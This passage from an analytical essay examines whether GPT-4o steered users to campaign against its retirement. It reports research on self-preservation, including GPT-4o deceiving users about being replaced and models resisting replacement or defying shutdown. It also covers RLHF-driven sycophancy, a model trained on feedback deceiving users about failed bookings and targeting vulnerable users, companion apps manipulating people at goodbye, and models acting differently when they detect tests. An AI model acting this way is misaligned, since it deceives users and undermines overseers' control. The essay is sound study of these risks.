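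But the aim is stored in her account, not in GPT-4o. She can delete the note or turn memory off. If she leaves it there, the note will outlast the model, and after 13 February GPT-4o's replacement might keep helping her campaign to bring GPT-4o back. The note also doesn't appear in anyone else's chats, so GPT-4o couldn't use memory to organise its users.

OpenAI may train its models on people's conversations and memories unless they opt out, so one person's chats can slowly affect other accounts by changing the weights of a later model. That couldn't have helped GPT-4o coordinate anything while it was running.

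Long-running agents are a bigger problem for the premise. An agent may produce far more text during a task than the model can take in at once, so developers often have it write notes on its aim and progress and read them back later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest models turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. That task requires keeping to an aim over a very large number of steps, even if someone else set it.

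So the claim that "current models have no persistent goals" is out of date for AI products in late 2026. The sceptic can still say that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had a separate memory for each user and no memory shared across users.

### Goals and dispositions

A model could have a lasting goal without remembering past conversations, because its weights persist. Training could in principle have given GPT-4o an aim of staying in use that was present at the start of every conversation. Sceptics who deny that this happened have to look at how the model behaves.

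A system with a goal acts to bring about some outcome, and changes its methods when one fails. A disposition is only a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. A doll might play "Don't go!" whenever a child puts it down. Children may play with it for longer as a result, but the doll isn't trying to keep them there, and it would play the same recording if the room were empty. A lonely friend who wants you to stay will also say "don't go", but if that doesn't work, they may offer you dinner or bring up something you've been meaning to discuss.

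Models acquire dispositions much more easily than goals. Training produces a great many dispositions, some of them unintended, and training on user approval is one source. These dispositions matter in a chatbot because a single set of weights answers millions of people.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model pleads to survive in 1% of the conversations where a user brings up its retirement. Most users would never see a plea, and those who did might think it was a quirk of their own chat. A million such conversations would contain about 10,000 pleas, and if the conversations don't affect one another, the total would nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300. About that many people would receive much the same appeal, even though the model has no information in any one conversation about the others.

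If a million people asked their friends what to do about GPT-4o's retirement, some friends would suggest a petition, others would be glad to see the model go, and most would have little interest. Their opinions would partly cancel out. A tendency in a model's weights pushes all its users in the same direction, even if it rarely shows up, so its effects add up in a way that the effects of human advice usually don't.

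A tendency this rare is also easy to miss. A developer who ran 50 test conversations about retirement would see no pleading about 60% of the time, since 0.99 to the 50th power is about 0.6. But because everyone uses the same model, a developer who did notice the pleading could reduce it in every conversation with one change to the model's standing instructions.

Ten thousand pleas from a model might lead to little protest. If one user in 50 responded by signing a petition, there would be 200 signatures, under 1% of the 21,900 on the main GPT-4o petition. If half of them signed, there would be 5,000. The example shows that a model can push users on this scale without a plan, but not whether GPT-4o made such a push.

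### Tests of self-preservation

Researchers have tested whether models favour their own continuation, and one of the tests used GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former research leader at OpenAI, published it in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, on 11 June 2025, two months before the first withdrawal. He called the post *Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?*

Adler told GPT-4o to play ScubaGPT, software that divers might rely on for their safety. He then said he wanted to replace it with a program that made better decisions in life-threatening situations. GPT-4o could carry out the replacement, or stay in place and pretend to the user that it had been replaced. Similar scenarios involved a pilot's safety software, people with diabetes and soldiers on a battlefield. According to Zeff (2025), in *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios*, GPT-4o pretended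 up to 72% of the time, but only 18% of the time in some scenarios. Adler didn't find the behaviour in o3, and suggested this might be because OpenAI trained o3 to reason about its safety policies before answering.

The range from 18% to 72% is more informative than either figure. If GPT-4o had a firm goal of staying in use, we would expect fairly similar results however Adler described the situation. The results fit better with a disposition that some descriptions trigger much more readily than others.

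Adler also found that when he showed ChatGPT the ScubaGPT scenario and asked whether it was a test, it answered yes roughly 100% of the time. In his post, which Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* quotes, he accepts that the model might choose differently in a situation it took to be real. That caveat is fair, but the question itself may prompt the answer, and the result doesn't establish that GPT-4o was treating the scenario as a test when it made its choice.

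In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested models without asking them directly about survival. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. Each model faced each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. They define the self-preservation rate as the share of scenarios in which the model's role decided its answer, meaning it argued for keeping the old system when it was the old system and for switching when it was the new one.

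The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. When models were the system in use, they brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. When models judged the scenarios as outsiders, their verdicts agreed well with the answers models gave as the replacement, and much less well with the answers they gave as the system in use.

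Migliarini and colleagues take this as evidence that models resist replacement, but plain advocacy would produce a similar pattern. The replacement was always the better system on average, so a neutral judge would usually side with whoever argued for it. The researchers acknowledge that the rate measures what models choose, not why.

GPT-4o wasn't among the models they tested, but some of their results bear on its case:

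- Resistance fell when the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one. In another test, with real models and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with its own newer model, which is the kind of change that met least resistance.
- GPT-5.2, which the #keep4o campaigners were complaining about when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, had a rate of 61.3%, against 20.3% for GPT-5.1. Arguing for its own continued use in a test evidently doesn't make a model one that people will fight for.
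- Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its low rate partly by giving way. As the system in use it accepted nearly any challenger, including some with worse scores, so a low rate isn't proof of good judgment.

A model can also acquire this sort of resistance without being trained to resist. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on short answers about what the word "I" refers to. In one set of answers, the model is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists, and in another it is the process currently running. They filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value.

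They then asked each model to approve or reject various changes. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a plan to delete every copy of them 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Those that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell, so the training hadn't made the models more resistant to change in general. A model that identified with its weights also became more willing to accept shutdown if an identical copy would carry on elsewhere.

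This weakens any argument that GPT-4o can't have favoured its survival because OpenAI never trained it to. Hao and Ho point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, forbids a model to pursue self-preservation as an end in itself but doesn't specify what the "self" is. But they trained their models directly, so their results don't show whether a user could have the same effect by telling GPT-4o, in conversation, that it was a person called Rui who would die in February.

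Other shutdown tests have produced more dramatic results, including blackmail. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a test in which seven models defied instructions in order to keep another model running.

The newest evidence from developers comes from system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's cards include an assessment of "model welfare", which covers what a model's answers indicate about its own situation. *Model Welfare*, a summary of one of them, reports that the model's answers described retirement as acceptable if Anthropic archived its weights instead of deleting them. When seven versions of Claude rated how they felt about 18 topics, retirement and having no say over their successors got the lowest ratings. Anthropic wrote that a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5, "presents as broadly psychologically settled" (quoted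 in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos*). Mowshowitz adds that the model was heavily sceptical of its own reports about itself. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November.

These answers are much milder than a plea for survival, but they are also getting harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a finding from the Mythos 5.2 card. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model's internal states suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that accepts retirement calmly in an audit might not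 respond the same way to a distraught user.

None of these tests put a model in a conversation with such a user. Adler asked whether GPT-4o would deceive people to keep a piece of software running, Migliarini and colleagues asked for purchasing advice, and Hao and Ho had a maintainer propose the changes. The results make it plausible that a model could favour its own survival, but they don't show how often GPT-4o's replies did so when someone mentioned that it was being retired.

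### Acting out a story

Many people think such tests measure only how a language model continues a story. If it is given the beginning of a story about an AI facing shutdown, the most likely continuation is one in which the AI fights back. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a test that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, had summed up with the words "They want to survive like we do." The researchers gave a chatbot the aim of promoting renewable energy at all costs, then showed it a company email explaining that it was being shut down because the company had abandoned that aim. The material even explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server.

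When the magazine's writer asked Hinton about this, Hinton argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it needs to survive. He may well be right about what capable agents will tend to do, but the renewable energy test isn't good evidence for his claim, because the prompt supplied the motive, the threat and the means of escape.

A related criticism is that some models resist shutdown only because their instructions conflict. If a prompt tells a model to finish a task and also to allow itself to be shut down, it may keep working because it gave the first instruction more weight. Migliarini and colleagues cite this objection, made by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, as a reason for designing their own test differently, but their test also tells the model what role to play.

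The objection that GPT-4o was only playing a role in a story seriously weakens the claim that it wanted to survive, but barely affects the claim that its replies influenced people. *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about tests of an earlier reasoning model, gives Apollo Research's answer to the same objection, which is that models that were only playing evil AIs could still do real harm once in use.

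The story was also easy to supply in GPT-4o's case. A user who wrote "they're killing you on Friday, are you scared?" had given it a plot, a deadline and a role. OpenAI did something similar when it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch. When a company announces a retirement, many users will give the same model the same story within days.

Some users who got a farewell speech had only mentioned the retirement in passing and hadn't asked for one. The argument that the speech was only a story is a good answer to anyone who thinks it was sincere, but these users might still sign the petition because of the speech.

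### A plan and a push

To pursue a plan across its users, GPT-4o would have had to keep track of them, find out which appeals had worked, drop the ones that hadn't, and give different people different things to do. ChatGPT gave it no way of doing this, because what it learned from one user reached others only when users passed it on, as when people posted the seeds that Lopez collected. The sceptic can therefore rule out a campaign that GPT-4o directed.

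A model without lasting goals could still push many users in the same direction, because that requires only that the same weights respond in similar ways to similar conversations. Its influence could also persist within a single account if a suggestion became a saved note and then a project that lasted for months. A sceptic therefore has to argue that GPT-4o's push was small, since its lack of plans doesn't rule out influence. The size of the push depends on how often GPT-4o's replies favoured keeping the model and how often users acted on those replies, and nobody appears to have published a figure for either.

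## How training on user approval produces warmth

The warmth that GPT-4o's defenders missed came from the model's training. OpenAI could have produced that warmth without wanting people to become attached to the model. If people rate warm replies a little higher than plain ones, training a model towards highly rated replies will make it warm.

### From ratings to replies

Preference training usually begins with comparisons. A developer shows people two replies to the same message, asks which is better, and uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the reward model estimates the chance that a person will prefer A as

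P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance that people prefer A depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap in A's favour grows. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A.

Suppose a user writes that they have had a terrible week at work. Two replies give the same advice, one warmly and one plainly, and 60% of raters prefer the warm one. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap between the replies' reward scores is ln(1.5), about 0.41.

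The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. Chasing the score alone could push it into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training looks for the mix of replies that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new mix, old mix).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new mix of replies has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

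With only two kinds of reply, we can solve this by hand. Raising the share of warm replies a little adds reward at a constant rate, which is the gap of ln(1.5). It also adds to the penalty, at a rate of β times the difference between the logarithms of the new and old odds of a warm reply. The best mix is the one where these two rates are equal, which gives

new odds = old odds × e^(ln(1.5)/β) = old odds × 1.5^(1/β).

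If 20% of replies were warm before training, the odds of a warm reply were 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, which raises them to about 14.4. About 93.5% of replies are then warm.

Only a modest majority of raters preferred the warm reply, but the trained model now gives it almost always, even to people like the four in ten raters who preferred the plain one. The reward model estimated the raters' preference correctly, so a developer checking it for errors would find none. The table shows the share of warm replies after training for other majorities and penalties, starting from 20% in every case.

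| Raters who prefer the warm reply | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 21.3% | 27.2% | 35.8% |
| 60% | 27.3% | 65.5% | 93.5% |
| 75% | 42.9% | 98.4% | over 99.9% |

A low starting share of warm replies only partly limits their growth. With a 60% majority favoring them and β = 0.1, they would still rise from 1% to 37% of replies.

Real training is messier, because some warm replies score better than others, developers combine several kinds of reward, and no training run reaches the exact optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generalized the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a penalty of 0.1 is a β of 10 in their paper.) They study sycophancy only in the narrow sense of agreeing with a false belief the user has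 expressed.

They prove that light training makes a behaviour more common if the replies that show it score higher on average than those that don't. A behaviour can fail this test even if most raters prefer it. Suppose that in nine pairs of replies out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user, but in the tenth pair 99% prefer the reply that corrects the user. The average score gap is then slightly negative, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, and agreement becomes less common. Warmth probably provokes such strong rejection less often than a flat falsehood does, which would make it easier to amplify.

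Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they generated several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

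Training on approval doesn't push every reply towards flattery, and on most of these questions it would have favoured truthful replies. But when somebody has had a terrible week, a warm reply and a plain one may be equally accurate, so a preference for accuracy would not limit the warmth.

Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy that subtracts just enough from the score of each sycophantic reply to cancel its advantage. In the worked example, taking 0.41 off every warm reply would keep their share at 20%. The researchers haven't tested the remedy in training, and developers can apply it only to behaviours they have thought to measure.

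### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not track sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in late April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains how it trains models for ChatGPT and what went wrong.

OpenAI gives a model prompts, rates its replies with several reward signals, and adjusts it towards the higher-rated ones. The signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's rules, and whether users like them. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

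Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. But the automated evaluations were good, and users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, a trial that gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI launched it, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous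 version, which took about a day.

This episode is the best evidence that GPT-4o's character could change in a way nobody at OpenAI intended. OpenAI's rules discourage sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but it still released a sycophantic model because the people who tried it approved of it. OpenAI didn't say how much the thumbs-up data contributed compared with the other changes, so the episode doesn't show the effect of user ratings alone.

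The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days, so it doesn't directly explain the attachment that people showed in August. But user ratings may also have contributed to the warmth of the GPT-4o that people mourned. OpenAI's first notice about the rollback describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, although its later account describes that feedback as an addition in April. OpenAI has described five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, but hasn't published how much each relied on users' approval.

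### Warmth and agreement

A warm reply can be accurate, so a developer might hope to keep the warmth that people like and leave out the sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer also makes it more sycophantic. They took real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each reply in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and asked the models questions with checkable answers.

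The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. When the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth is the likely cause of the damage, though the two sets of rewritten replies may have differed in other ways. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did as well as the originals, apart from a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score. A developer that relied on those tests would have missed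 most of the damage.

The researchers trained these models on examples rather than ratings, so the experiment shows what may accompany warmth however a developer produces it, but not that approval produces warmth. They think models pick up this pattern from human writing, where people who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone.

People also trust a model more when it agrees with them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a sycophantic model trusted its ability and integrity 6% to 9% more than people who had used a non-sycophantic one. If people give better ratings to models they trust, training on those ratings will make models more agreeable.

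### Liking it now and wanting it later

The 60% majority in the worked example is invented but realistic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, all running GPT-4o's November 2024 version. One affirmed the user's views, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the user. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% of people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people preferred it to both of the others, so at least 54.6% would have chosen it in a comparison with either one alone.

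The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have known that they weren't choosing better information.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some had no AI to talk to, and the rest had twelve conversations about personal matters with a chatbot in one of the three styles. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it kept no memory between conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. The researchers chose topics on which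 the user might be making a mistake, so these effects may be larger than in everyday use.

A four-week trial suggests that growing attachment doesn't always mean people have found something they value. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of the pattern Gausen described, in which people seek more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. The researchers altered the internal activity of an openly available Llama model to make it seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. They then randomly assigned the versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked to the model every weekday.

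On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet their sadness when conversations ended increased over the month, and more steeply than it did with the colder versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future, an effect the researchers didn't detect in people who had only one conversation.

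Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers usually train on overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking AI in the long run. Training on approval may also reinforce itself. If a few weeks with a warm model make people want more warmth from AI, their ratings will favour warmer models in the next round of training. The trial didn't follow anyone through such a cycle, but it did show that exposure changes demand.

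Ratings from ordinary use raise a similar concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations flagged for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a user's beliefs, values or actions become less their own. Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to the average one. This is weak evidence that users liked the troubling part, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better reply. But it does show that developers can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to find this kind of problem.

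### Models that adapt to whoever rates them

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations with a model, whereas ChatGPT users who click the thumbs-up button are judging their own, in which they have described themselves, often in detail. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people favour answers that match their own mistakes.

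Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme version of this problem. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, they wanted to book a ticket but didn't know the booking tool had failed.

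The model began with safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. The simulated users had rated those replies highly, and training made such replies more common, although nobody had instructed the model to give them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the drug setting vulnerable to this kind of influence and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and sensible advice to nearly everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart by what the conversation revealed. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data for the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings. It learned instead to talk people out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy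 often showed little or no change.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It does show why a developer should worry about a small group, since behaviour aimed at 2% of users would barely change average approval across all users, the kind of figure OpenAI used in its A/B tests. GPT-4o's most devoted users were a much smaller share of ChatGPT's users than 2%. There is no evidence that OpenAI's training singled them out, but good average results wouldn't have ruled it out.

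### Apps that resist goodbyes

Some chatbots produce text that plays on attachment even when a user is only leaving for the evening. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The tactics included guilt, claims that the companion would suffer, hints of something interesting still to come, and role-played physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental well-being, produced none.

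The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies. Those who received a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages, while those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6. Participants stayed out of curiosity and sometimes anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. About three-quarters of those who kept talking after a manipulative reply said again that they wanted to leave.

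The reply closest to a plea for survival was one of the least effective. When Jessie told people that it existed solely for them and needed them, they sent only 0.93 more messages on average. In a separate experiment, this reply also made people much more likely to say they would give up the app. A needy chatbot mostly puts strangers off, so training on the approval of all users would probably discourage open pleading. But people who had talked to GPT-4o for a year weren't strangers, and the researchers suggest that guilt may need a closer relationship to work.

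De Freitas and colleagues don't establish what caused these farewells. Preference training could have produced them, but developers could also have written instructions for them, in which case the effect was intentional. Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave this way.

### A recipe and a conversation

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still see nothing unusual in them. All companies design products to appeal to people, and OpenAI adjusted its chatbot until raters liked it, much as Coca-Cola adjusts a recipe until tasters do. On this view, any influence the chatbot had was the company's, and companies have always influenced their customers.

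The sceptic is right that OpenAI is responsible, even if we say that "the AI" influenced users. OpenAI chose the reward signals and their weights, and it launched the April update despite its testers' doubts. But by August 2025 the influence was working against the company, because OpenAI wanted people to use GPT-5 and their affection for GPT-4o was the main obstacle. This isn't unique to AI, since decades of advertising had taught people to love the old Coke, and that love worked against Coca-Cola when it replaced the drink in 1985.

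New Coke did well in taste tests, and the April update did well in A/B tests, but neither kind of test predicted how people would react once everybody had the product.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Coca-Cola knows what is in its drink, but OpenAI learned only after releasing GPT-4o that it had made the model sycophantic. A recipe is also the same for everyone. If 60% of tasters prefer a sweeter drink, the rest get something they like less, and some will stop buying it. A chatbot's reply depends on what each person has written, so training can find a different way to win each kind of user's approval, as it did for Williams and colleagues.

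We shouldn't exaggerate this adaptation. Kirk and colleagues found that letting a model draw on some participants' earlier conversations made little difference to how engaging they found it or to most measures of attachment. A product can please people without remembering them for months if it responds well to their current message.

The most important difference for the backlash is that a chatbot can discuss its own withdrawal, and training on approval affects what it says. A user who is sad about GPT-4o's retirement will probably rate a reply that shares their sadness above one that praises GPT-5. If enough people give such ratings, training on them will tend to make the model treat its retirement as a loss, even though no rater was trying to keep it in use. If that changed what users did, the model would have steered them without anyone planning it. Whether this happened is unknown, because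 OpenAI hasn't published how it trained GPT-4o for such conversations.

### Whose preference is it?

Something outside a person can shape a preference that is still their own. People like the food they grew up with because somebody else cooked it for them, and we still consider the taste theirs. So if user approval shaped GPT-4o and GPT-4o then shaped what its users liked, we might doubt that their wish to keep it was their own, but the outside influence alone can't settle the matter.

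The philosopher John Christman proposed a better test in the early 1990s. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they wouldn't reject it after learning how they came to have it. A GPT-4o user who learns that the model was kind to her because raters had preferred kind replies might not mind, just as a patient might not mind that a nurse learned a gentle manner in training. Many #keep4o campaigners know a good deal about how OpenAI trains its models and still want GPT-4o back, so their preference seems to pass Christman's test.

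Now suppose she loved the model because it kept telling her that her business plan was brilliant. If she learns that training for warmth makes models more likely to confirm users' mistakes, she may feel cheated. Her wish to keep GPT-4o depended on praise that she would have discounted had she known the reason for it. Christman's test therefore treats warmth and sycophancy differently, even when both come from the same model.

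Another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, asked in 1971 whether people want to have the desires that move them. An unwilling smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. The people who kept talking to Jessie while repeating that they wanted to leave were in a similar position. The 23% of participants in the four-week trial whose sadness at parting grew while their liking for the AI fell may have been too. But a larger group, 45%, became both sadder to part and fonder of the AI, which looks more like a friendship or hobby that they would endorse. Kirk and colleagues estimate that, compared with the colder versions, relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case of the troubling pattern, in which sadness grew while liking fell, for every 23 users, so most of those cases would have occurred anyway.

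Both tests ask users to judge their own desires, and the product may have affected their judgment. In the same trial, a month with relationship-seeking AI increased people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100. Someone who believes that GPT-4o can suffer will naturally endorse their wish to save it. They would pass Frankfurt's test, even though the model's manner may have helped create that belief.

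The same regress applies to people, since parents, churches and spouses also shape the standards by which we judge their influence on us. We usually accept that people's desires are their own if they endorse them, unless deception or pressure produced the endorsement. By that standard, a user who valued GPT-4o for its kindness or its prose had a preference of their own, even though training on approval helped to produce it. It is harder to say the same of a user who wanted to save GPT-4o because its replies described it as afraid to die.

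## Who started and wrote the protests

The sceptic's third premise, that the protests began with users reacting to a company's decision, combines three claims: users thought of protesting, they wrote the words, and the reasons were their own. Any of these could be false while the others are true. If a man asks his daughter to write to the council about a broken streetlight, the complaint is his even though she chose the words. If a canvasser alarms him with a false story about the council and suggests he write a letter, he writes it himself, but the idea and the reason came from the canvasser.

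### Who proposed acting

Posting under #keep4o rose and fell with OpenAI's decisions, and Lai dates the first petitions and testimonials to within hours of GPT-4o's removal in August 2025. GPT-4o had little chance to suggest anything in that first round, because OpenAI gave no notice and most users learned of the removal only after it happened. One user, whose companion was called Hugh, regretted never getting the chance to say goodbye.

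Users suggested tactics to one another. Dana, in *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, pleaded with OpenAI on its own forum to reconsider. Another member pointed out that OpenAI staff would soon answer the public's questions in a Reddit AMA, and urged everyone who loved GPT-4o to keep commenting there. Users flooded the session, and Altman gave way.

In early 2026 users had fifteen days to discuss the retirement with GPT-4o itself, but the visible organising happened between people. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) describes a campaign run through Reddit and the hashtag. Fortune reported that when Altman appeared on the live technology show TBPN that February, a co-host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. About 11% of the posts that Wu classified were mainly about collective action, such as sharing petitions. These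 posts show users passing proposals on, but not whether somebody first got the idea from a conversation with GPT-4o.

The main petition doesn't fit the pattern. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), it began in April 2025, four months before OpenAI first removed the model. It asked the company to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API, though nobody had publicly threatened to remove it. OpenAI announced that month that it would retire GPT-4, an older model, which may have worried people who preferred GPT-4o. Lopez's Spiral Personas also multiplied that month, though no public evidence connects them to the petition. Many of the signatures came only after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement.

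There is little public evidence that the model raised the subject of its retirement before users did. The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day* (2026) collected reactions from Reddit, including one user's account of GPT-4o mentioning its deprecation before they had explained it. Another user complained that the chatbot kept insisting "it's not over". Both are users' descriptions, not transcripts.

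The first may also have an ordinary explanation. The same article reproduces an unconfirmed screenshot of the standing instructions that campaigners accuse OpenAI of adding, which include the model's retirement date, 13 February. If the screenshot is genuine, OpenAI had put the subject into conversations where the user hadn't raised it. The instructions were meant to calm people down, but a model given that date can bring it up in a chat about something else.

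*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, and the AI relationships community is heartbroken* (2026) describes a better candidate for influence. A user had just said a final goodbye to a companion called Avery and cancelled their subscription. They wrote that Avery's goodbyes had broken their heart and that Avery was "so distraught". GPT-4o's replies evidently made the parting worse. But the two had already tried to make GPT-5.2 work, and the user thought Avery "wasn't even there". Most people would cancel a service that no longer provided what they were paying for, even without a distressing farewell.

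None of these accounts describes GPT-4o urging someone, unprompted, to campaign against its retirement, and nobody appears to have published a conversation in which it did. This is only modest evidence that such conversations were rare, because chats are private and OpenAI hasn't released an analysis of GPT-4o's replies to users who discussed its retirement. Campaigners who had such a chat would also have good reason to keep quiet about it, since critics would use it to dismiss the whole movement.

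ChatGPT has urged people to go public about other things. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT tells users to alert the media* describes a man named Eugene who accused the chatbot of lying to him and nearly getting him killed. ChatGPT then claimed that it had manipulated him and had broken twelve other people in the same way, and it encouraged him to expose the scheme to journalists. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that the chatbot repeatedly recommended one journalist by name, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times*, to people in distress or caught up in conspiracy theories.

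So ChatGPT was clearly capable of suggesting that a user write to somebody influential. But Eugene's case is poor evidence that such suggestions help the model survive, because following the advice could only make ChatGPT look dangerous. The replies fit a thriller in which the hero uncovers a plot and must warn the world. If the story is that OpenAI is about to kill GPT-4o, the obvious next step is a campaign to stop it.

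### Who wrote the words

Within days of the GPT-5 launch, the OpenAI employee roon described getting private messages asking for GPT-4o's return. Roon wrote that many were "clearly written by 4o" and that this was becoming "a bit hair raising". Another user, kache, replied, "that's the scary thing they weren't written by 4o". Kellogg, who reproduced the exchange, thought kache might be right.

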